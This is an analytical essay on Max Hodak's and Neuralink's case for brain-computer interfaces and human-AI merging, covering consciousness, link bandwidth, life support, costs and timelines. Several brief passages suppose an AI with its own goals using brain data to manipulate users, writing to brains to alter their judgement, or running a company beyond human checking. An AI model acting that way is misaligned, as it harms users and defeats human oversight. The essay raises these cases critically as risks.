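If brains and chips can both be intelligent, intelligence is substrate-independent, which means it can exist in different materials. Hodak doesn't assume the same of experience. In his view, the brain is both intelligent and conscious. AI research has taken up intelligence and BCI research has taken up consciousness, so he expects them to produce different kinds of machine. He eventually wants machines that are both intelligent and conscious, which people could join through very fast connections.

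The two projects might not stay separate. Scientific American describes the global neuronal workspace theory, which implies that truly intelligent machines would also be conscious. If it is right, AI companies could create conscious machines without studying a brain implant. Pearce (2020) holds in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* that a full superintelligence would have to master the subjective side of the mind as well as the formal side. By his definition, a machine that reasoned brilliantly but felt nothing would be incomplete. Hodak's division works only if a machine can be highly intelligent without being conscious, which researchers have not established.

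The division matters most for uploading, which means copying a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. In Hodak's interview with Arena Magazine, Zafar warned that an upload might keep a person's intelligence but lose their conscious experience, and that no one could reliably tell. A good copy would reproduce whatever makes the person talk about their feelings, so it would tell the person's family that it felt fine. The family would have no reason to doubt it, and the original person might already be dead.

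The philosopher David Chalmers argued against this worry in 1995. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience faded along the way, at some stage a person thinking clearly would insist that they saw bright red while seeing only a dull pink. Chalmers found it hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience, and concluded that the chips would probably preserve it. Hodak could answer that experience depends on how the hardware holds a moment together, as his theory of binding says. But that would be a problem for his plan to test consciousness from the inside, because anyone who gradually replaced their own brain to check whether experience survived would report that it had, even if it hadn't.

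### Musk's reason for starting Neuralink

Hodak says Musk saw earlier than most people where AI was heading, and founded Neuralink so that AI would "upgrade humanity" instead of leaving it behind. The argument is that humans became more intelligent than other animals, took over the planet, and now keep their closest living relatives "in glass boxes so they don't go extinct". On this view, AI will become more intelligent than humans, and people who remain separate from it could end up like those apes, so they should become part of it. Fortune reports that Musk also wants to help patients, but sees this as a first step towards giving healthy people superpowers.

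Sam Altman, who put Hodak in touch with Musk, made a similar argument in 2017. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* quotes him as writing that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge successfully.

The comparison with apes gives a good reason to worry about superintelligence, but it leaves out goals. Humans threaten apes because they want the forest for other uses and are clever enough to take it. An AI that cared about people would be much less dangerous, and one that did not might be dangerous even to people connected to it. The argument also omits other responses, such as building AI more slowly or making it safe without connecting it to anyone's brain.

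Hodak accepts the danger and thinks "there's something to" merging, but he calls BCI a "longevity-adjacent" story because its immediate use is to keep people alive and well. Heart disease and cancer kill more people than anything else, and doctors can't reliably cure either. Hodak would like to avoid the problem by treating the rest of the body as a set of replaceable parts that support the brain. Implants would carry sights, sounds and movements, and machines would do the work of failing organs. Vessel, a small project at Science, aims to make such machines portable. But brains also age, and neither a retinal chip nor an artificial lung would stop Alzheimer's disease.

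On this view, the first people to merge would be those with the most to gain from surgery. Hodak expects implants to go to very disabled patients first, then to older people as their bodies fail. He thinks implants will eventually give some patients abilities that healthy people envy. He doesn't expect healthy 30-year-olds to have brain surgery soon, whereas Musk's argument depends on a large part of humanity joining.

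### How fast the connection would be

Supporters of merging often want a faster link between people and computers. Hodak puts speech at about 40 bits per second, typing at about 20, and implants that read movement signals at about 10. His figure for speech is consistent with a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, which found an average of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages.

Newer implants that decode speech are faster than Hodak's 10 bits per second. In 2025, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that a man with motor neurone disease averaged 56 words per minute using one at home. Justin Jude and colleagues reported the same year that a paralysed person had typed 22 words per minute by trying to move their fingers on an imagined keyboard. English speakers say roughly 150 words per minute, so at 40 bits per second each word carries 16 bits, and the 1,200-bit message is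 about 75 words long.

| Route | Approximate rate | Time for 1,200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 40 bits per second | 30 seconds |
| Typing | 20 bits per second | 1 minute |
| Speech implant, 56 words per minute | 15 bits per second | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Movement implant, Hodak's figure | 10 bits per second | 2 minutes |
| Typing implant, 22 words per minute | 6 bits per second | 3 minutes 25 seconds |

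The comparison is rough because researchers usually rate cursor implants by how quickly someone can select targets on a screen, not by the information in a sentence. But none of these implants conveys information nearly as fast as ordinary speech. Paradromics, another implant company, reported more than 200 bits per second in 2025, enough to send the message in six seconds. It measured that rate by using an implant's recordings to identify which sounds sheep were hearing, so the figure reflects how much an implant can record, not how fast a person can express a thought. Hodak says he wouldn't have serious brain surgery for a 10-bit connection.

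### Whether people would slow the system down

Better electrodes may not remove the limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second in tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in vastly more. They predicted that Musk would communicate with a computer through Neuralink at about that speed and might as well use a telephone. Their estimate for thought is lower than Coupé's for speech because the two groups count information differently, but in either case a person has to decide what to say before any device can send it.

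Suppose a merged person runs a company with an AI that makes a thousand decisions per minute. If the person checks each one, the company moves at human speed and loses to competitors that don't check. If the person checks only a few, the AI is running the company, even if it has a fast connection to the person's brain.

Hodak's answer is to change the brain as well as its connection to computers. He told Arena Magazine that surgeons might one day add patches of cortex already trained to reason, which would improve the quality of people's decisions more than their speed. This would address the bottleneck directly if it worked, but nobody has shown that it can. A brain that kept up with superintelligence this way might also depend mostly on its added parts.

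Others think people could set the goals and leave the details to AI. *Humanity's Next Leap* compares the future user to the chief executive of a vast organisation, who doesn't read every email but can still decide what the organisation is for. This is a reasonable picture of how people might work with AI, but they wouldn't need an implant to do so, since a few sentences are enough to state a goal. The essay also concedes that a better user interface might be all people need.

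### Whether a connection would align an AI's goals

In early 2024, a policy researcher argued in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that merging would help solve the alignment problem, getting AI to pursue what people want, by "inextricably conjoining" the interests of humans and AI. A brain-computer connection does not do this by itself, because it carries information, and two parties can exchange a lot of information while wanting different things. An ape with a fast link to the brain of a man who planned to clear its forest would learn about the plan sooner but would still lose the forest.

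In one of the better versions of the argument, *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that an AI with access to brain data might describe someone's desires better than they could, because people find it hard to put everything they value into words. That knowledge could help an AI whose goal was already to serve its user, but an AI with other goals could use it to manipulate them.

A supporter could also say that a true merger would leave no separate AI to have its own goals. In Hodak's strongest sense of merging, the machine's activity would become part of the person's experience. But even an ordinary mind contains conflicting desires, and people act on impulses they regret. If the artificial part did most of the thinking, its goals might always override those of the biological part. A successful merger would also align the AI with one person, who might be greedy or cruel, and everyone else would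 face a human with superintelligent abilities.

The hardest problem for merging as a safety plan is that people should let an AI write to their brains only if they already have good reason to trust it. Researchers would first have to solve much of the alignment problem without merging. Merging might then be worth doing for other reasons, but it would no longer be what made AI safe.

### Control of a device that writes to the brain

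Devices can already change how people feel. Hodak describes a patient named Sarah, whose severe depression had resisted treatment for years. When doctors switched on electrodes in her brain, her mood improved at once. This helped her greatly, and it also shows why it matters who controls the settings. A company could adjust a device to keep its customers content, a hacker could break into it, and a government could order changes. A maker can also stop supporting its product, as happened to patients with Argus II implants.

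People usually protect themselves by noticing that something is wrong and objecting, but a device that writes to the brain could change the judgement they need to do this. An off switch wouldn't help a wearer who no longer wanted to use it. Engineers could reduce the danger by limiting what a device can stimulate, putting those limits in hardware that the AI can't alter, and letting an independent doctor check the wearer with the device off. They could also build links that only read from the brain, though the wearer would then gain much less from the AI.

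Those who favour merging reply that the alternatives are dangerous too. *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would require global surveillance and force, and that enhancing the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up. Its author expects the change to be gradual, perhaps using headsets and earphones instead of surgery, and points out that writing also changed how people think. Gradual change would give people time to find faults and turn back, but it would also let dependence build up before anyone had clearly decided to merge.

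The same essay calls for strong legal protection of brain data and raises the question of what a search warrant should mean when a device records someone's thoughts. Its author trusts individuals more than governments to decide how to merge, and hopes that people will be free to refuse, but doubts that markets alone would protect that freedom, because a worker whose rivals all had better brain connections might have to accept one to keep a job.

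## What Hodak expects by 2035 and after

Hodak expects AI and brain implants to transform the world within about ten years, though he gives far more dates for implants. In a conversation at a 2025 conference, released as Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep171 neuralink ai enhanced bodies transcript* (2025), he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and superintelligence were "definitely happening". He added that he had always felt he could see the future, but now he had an "event horizon" somewhere between 2030 and 2035. Speaking to Y Combinator in March 2026, he put that horizon at 2035. He also repeated his December 2025 remark that AI is "still not priced in", a phrase investors use for news that hasn't yet affected a share price.

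His forecasts for implants are easier to check.

| Source and date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshots Podcast, May 2025 | PRIMA on sale in Europe, and hopefully the United States, in early 2026 | European launch in July 2026; US launch expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Moonshots Podcast, May 2025 | An explanation within five years of how two experiences could become one | Unsolved |
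| TechCrunch, December 2025 | PRIMA on sale in summer 2026 | Correct for Europe |
| *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, December 2025 | Within four or five years, some patients see the injury that led to their implant as an opportunity | Too early to judge |
| TechCrunch, December 2025 | Biohybrid interfaces available to patients in need by 2035; the technology "really ubiquitous" by the late 2040s | Human tests of a biohybrid still to come |
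| Y Combinator, March 2026 | Close to normal sight, with colour and a wider view, possible within ten years | PRIMA gives a small black-and-white picture |

PRIMA reached Europe a few months later than Hodak forecast and will reach the United States at least a year late, which isn't bad for a medical device. But PRIMA had already finished its main trial when he made those forecasts. His bolder forecasts depend on devices that nobody has tested in a person.

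### The danger from AI

Hodak told Y Combinator that his p(doom), his estimate of the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is above zero but "well below" 50%. That could mean 5% or 30%, which would justify very different precautions. He gave no argument for the estimate there or in his interviews with TechCrunch, Arena Magazine and Scientific American. There is no scientific way to determine the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, but people can still give reasons for a guess.

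Hodak does give reasons for expecting large benefits from AI. In *Max Hodak*, a June 2026 Scientific American interview, he called AI a new industrial revolution that could transform the treatment of cancer, heart disease and brain degeneration. This is an argument that AI will be powerful, which people who fear it also believe. Axios, for example, describes a possible disaster in which an AI helps build much stronger versions of itself before humans understand it.

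At the 2025 conference, Hodak came closest to giving a reason to think people will stay in control. He said that transformers, the type of network behind language models, explain the brain's cortex fairly well but lack real agency. People make them act by running them in loops, and a human still supplies the prompt, so he raised the possibility that agency will stay with humans. This isn't very reassuring, because an AI that works for days on one instruction makes many choices that nobody prompted, and the person giving the instruction may want something harmful.

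In the Scientific American interview, Hodak complains about the regulation of medicine, not AI. He objects that even terminally ill patients can wait years for a promising treatment, and warns that within a decade Americans may have to travel abroad for the most advanced therapies. On who gains from AI, he told Y Combinator that intelligence will become widely available to people with "the agency to deploy it", but he didn't say what would happen to people whose jobs AI takes over.

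### How implants would spread beyond patients

Hodak expects implants to spread from severely disabled patients to older people as surgery becomes safer and devices improve. Even a basic device can justify dangerous surgery for someone with a severe disability. A device that partly restores sight or movement becomes worth having once age has weakened the natural ability. He expects the operation to make sense for people with milder and milder problems, until some devices outperform normal human abilities and healthy people start to envy patients.

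Implants may already give their users a small advantage in video games. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, is paralysed and controls a computer with his implant. He beat Hodak's interviewer from *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* at a video game and told him that he could move faster than ordinary players. Hodak agreed that an implant can save tens of milliseconds because the signal doesn't have to travel to a muscle. Some competitive players might envy that advantage, but few would have brain surgery to get it.

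Cochlear implants suggest that the move to healthy users could take a very long time. They have been on the market since the 1980s and work well for many deaf people, but people with normal hearing don't want them because natural hearing is better. Laser eye surgery is a more encouraging precedent for Hodak. Millions of people with fairly minor sight problems have paid for it, but the surgery is quick and rarely goes badly wrong. Brain implants would have to come much closer to that standard.

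Hodak expects different people to use different devices, and compares BCIs to pharmaceuticals, a category with many products. He thinks ultrasound might one day help people to sleep or concentrate without surgery. He says biohybrids are necessary only for some of the most demanding uses and will probably take longer to have a wide effect. The forecast that BCIs will be "really ubiquitous" by the late 2040s is plausible if it includes headsets, but much less plausible for living neurons grafted onto the brain.

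### Machines in place of organs

Hodak wants to treat every organ except the brain as a replaceable part, and says he would be disappointed to die of heart or pancreatic disease.

Vessel, Hodak's life-support project, grew out of a medical article about a 17-year-old in Boston whose lungs had failed. Hodak tells the story in Science Corporation's *Science Vessel*, published in December 2025. An ECMO machine, which adds oxygen to blood outside the body and pumps it back, kept the boy alive in intensive care while he waited for a transplant. He was awake, talking to friends and doing homework. Then a complication took him off the transplant list, and the machine became what his doctors called a bridge to nowhere. They stopped changing its oxygen filter, which clotted about a week later, and he died. Hodak thinks patients like the boy should be able to go home with the machine.

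By the end of 2025, the Vessel team was regularly keeping kidneys alive for 48 hours. Hodak wants to extend support to weeks, then years, and shrink ECMO machines to the size of a backpack. Transplant surgeons could use smaller machines much sooner. He told Y Combinator that similar equipment now supports more than 75% of the livers transplanted in the United States, but that each system costs about $500,000 and has to travel by private jet.

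Heart pumps show that temporary life support can become permanent. Doctors first used them to keep people alive until a transplant, and many patients now live at home with a pump and a set of batteries. In the large MOMENTUM 3 trial, 58% of people with the newer of two pumps were alive after five years. However, the power cable passes through the skin and can let in infection. Blood also tends to clot on artificial surfaces, so patients take blood thinners, which make bleeding more likely. ECMO carries the same dangers. Either a clot or a bleed can cause a stroke and injure the brain, the organ Hodak most wants to protect.

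The brain would also keep ageing, as its blood vessels stiffen and its connections deteriorate. Hodak hopes new brain tissue could compensate for dying neurons, but nobody has shown that grafted cells can take over a person's memories before the original cells die.

### A thousand years, or a simulated world

Hodak told Y Combinator that the first people to reach the age of 1,000 may well have been born already, and that there might be "many more people than you think". The second claim would be much harder to achieve. If everyone's annual risk of death stayed constant from the age of 30, one person in eight billion could be expected to reach 1,000 at a risk of about 2.3% a year, roughly what Americans in their early seventies face. For half of all people to reach it, the risk would have to be about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400, and accidents alone kill nearly that share of Americans each year. But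 an adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. For even a few people to reach 1,000, medicine would have to stop that increase for centuries, and replacing organs wouldn't do that for the brain.

TechCrunch also reported Hodak's prediction that in 2035 "patient number one" will be able to choose between dying of pancreatic cancer and being "inserted into the matrix". TechCrunch interpreted this as uploading the patient's consciousness, but Hodak may have meant keeping the living brain on life support and sending it artificial signals. That fits better with his view that reality is whatever reaches the brain along its nerves. He told Arena Magazine that people should build a simulated world because making things in software is much easier than making them from physical materials.

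Keeping the original brain would avoid the worry that an upload might not be conscious. Pancreatic cancer also suits the example, because it rarely spreads to the brain. But the patient would need a substitute for every vital organ and convincing signals for 43 pairs of nerves, and in 2026 PRIMA supplies one small patch of vision. This is very unlikely to be achieved by 2035. The patient would also depend completely on whoever ran the simulation and paid for it.

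### What success would cost

Hodak thinks health systems will struggle to pay for these technologies if they work, and his figures for PRIMA illustrate the problem. He estimates $200,000 per procedure and says Science would become profitable at 50 patients a month, which is 600 patients and $120 million a year. That is little compared with annual US health spending of about $5 trillion. But at the 2025 conference he seemed to put the whole patient population at about 250,000, and treating all of them would cost $50 billion, or 1% of annual US health spending. Twenty devices with the same price and number of patients would cost $1 trillion.

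Long-term life support would cost even more. Hodak says the Boston boy's intensive care cost half a million dollars a month. At that rate, care for one person costs $6 million every year, as much as 30 PRIMA procedures. Vessel would add to this problem unless it were far cheaper than present machines.

Hodak says the prices of phones and computers have fallen by almost 90% in twenty years while people spend more than ten times as much on them. He thinks this is good, but that a tenfold rise in health spending would be a "catastrophe". Health care already accounts for about 18% of the US economy, so ten times as much would exceed everything the country produces. Hodak expects "some kind of reckoning" but didn't propose a way to avoid it. Implant prices could fall as production grows, and people who can read again may need less help at home. But patients rarely pay the bill themselves, so makers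 have less reason to cut prices than phone companies do.

Science does not yet have enough customers to make a profit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in July (*脑机接口迎重大突破*, 2026) that the company planned dozens of implants this year and about 200 next year, a third of the number it needs for profit. Hodak says European health systems have paid about $150,000 in similar cases, and at that price 200 patients would bring in about $30 million. He wants PRIMA to fund the riskier research, because investors could lose interest in BCIs before any company earns a steady income. Investors are still interested for now, and part of Science's latest funding round will go to the biohybrid interface, according to *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026).

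### Joined minds, unequal access and hacking

Hodak thinks long-married couples might be the first to link their brains. If one partner had a terminal disease, the couple could connect for the last year of that partner's life, and the death of one brain might become "a stroke that you recover from". This seems to conflict with his rule that the sickest people get implants first, because the healthy partner would also need major brain surgery. Living kidney donors also accept an operation for someone else's benefit, but they don't risk changing who they are. The link might also leave the survivor with only vivid memories of the partner.

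Hodak told TechCrunch that larger groups might form too, perhaps "giant super organisms that correspond to world cultures", though he was unsure how people would use the technology. A group would need rules for leaving, and someone whose thoughts had blended with everyone else's might no longer be able to judge whether to leave.

Hodak said at the 2025 conference that people who connect to AI could gain a "huge advantage", and that societies needed to consider this. His plan to start with medical uses would limit the inequality at first, because Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, would cover most American PRIMA patients, including poor ones. But insurers don't usually pay to enhance healthy people, so the gap would widen once implants gave people better than normal abilities.

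Hodak seems less concerned about security. When TechCrunch asked about hacking, he replied, "I worry a lot more about Twitter than I do about these things". He meant that people can already manipulate others through what they see. The comparison is fair today, when social media reaches hundreds of millions of people and a PRIMA wearer can take off the glasses. It would stop being fair if his forecast of widespread implants came true, because an attacker could then reach as many people as a social network does, and those people couldn't look away as they can from a screen.

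### Whether implants could arrive in time

Hodak hopes to test a biohybrid in a person by about March 2028. Murat Günel, the neurosurgeon who will lead the US trials, said in *Max Hodak’s Science Corp. is preparing to place its first sensor* that it would be "optimistic" to expect them to begin in 2027. The trials will start with a sensor that contains no neurons. Surgeons first implanted PRIMA in patients around the end of 2017, and it received European approval about eight and a half years later. As a rough guide, a biohybrid first implanted in a patient in March 2028 would, at that pace, reach the market in late 2036.

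That is close to Hodak's date of 2035, but a device with living cells on the brain should take longer than a chip in the eye. Other implants have been slower. Researchers first gave a person control of a cursor through a brain implant in the late 1990s. Alexander reported in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* in June 2026 that the most advanced companies were only just moving from early feasibility studies to pivotal trials, which regulators use to decide on approval. A few trial patients could well have biohybrids by 2035, but routine treatment by then looks unlikely.

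AI is moving faster. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the month Hodak is targeting for his first human test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admits the company could fail to meet that goal, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. Altman also told Axios in September 2026 that AI models were improving faster than people could foresee. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. If he is right, such AI will probably exist before biohybrids are a normal treatment, and very probably before they are common.

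AI might also speed up the development of implants. Hodak told Scientific American that AI is already accelerating research in many fields, and better models could help design cells and electronics. But doctors would still have to wait three years to learn whether a graft was safe after that long. And if implants could be developed quickly only with the help of superhuman AI, they would come too late to influence how people built that AI.

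Implants are more likely to matter if society absorbs AI slowly. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher quoted by eWeek, argues that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have evolved over decades. If the transition lasted until the 2050s, people with implants might help decide how it ended. Hodak's plan to restore sight and extend life would be worth pursuing whether the transition is fast or slow, but Musk's plan to keep humanity from being left behind works only if the implants come in time.
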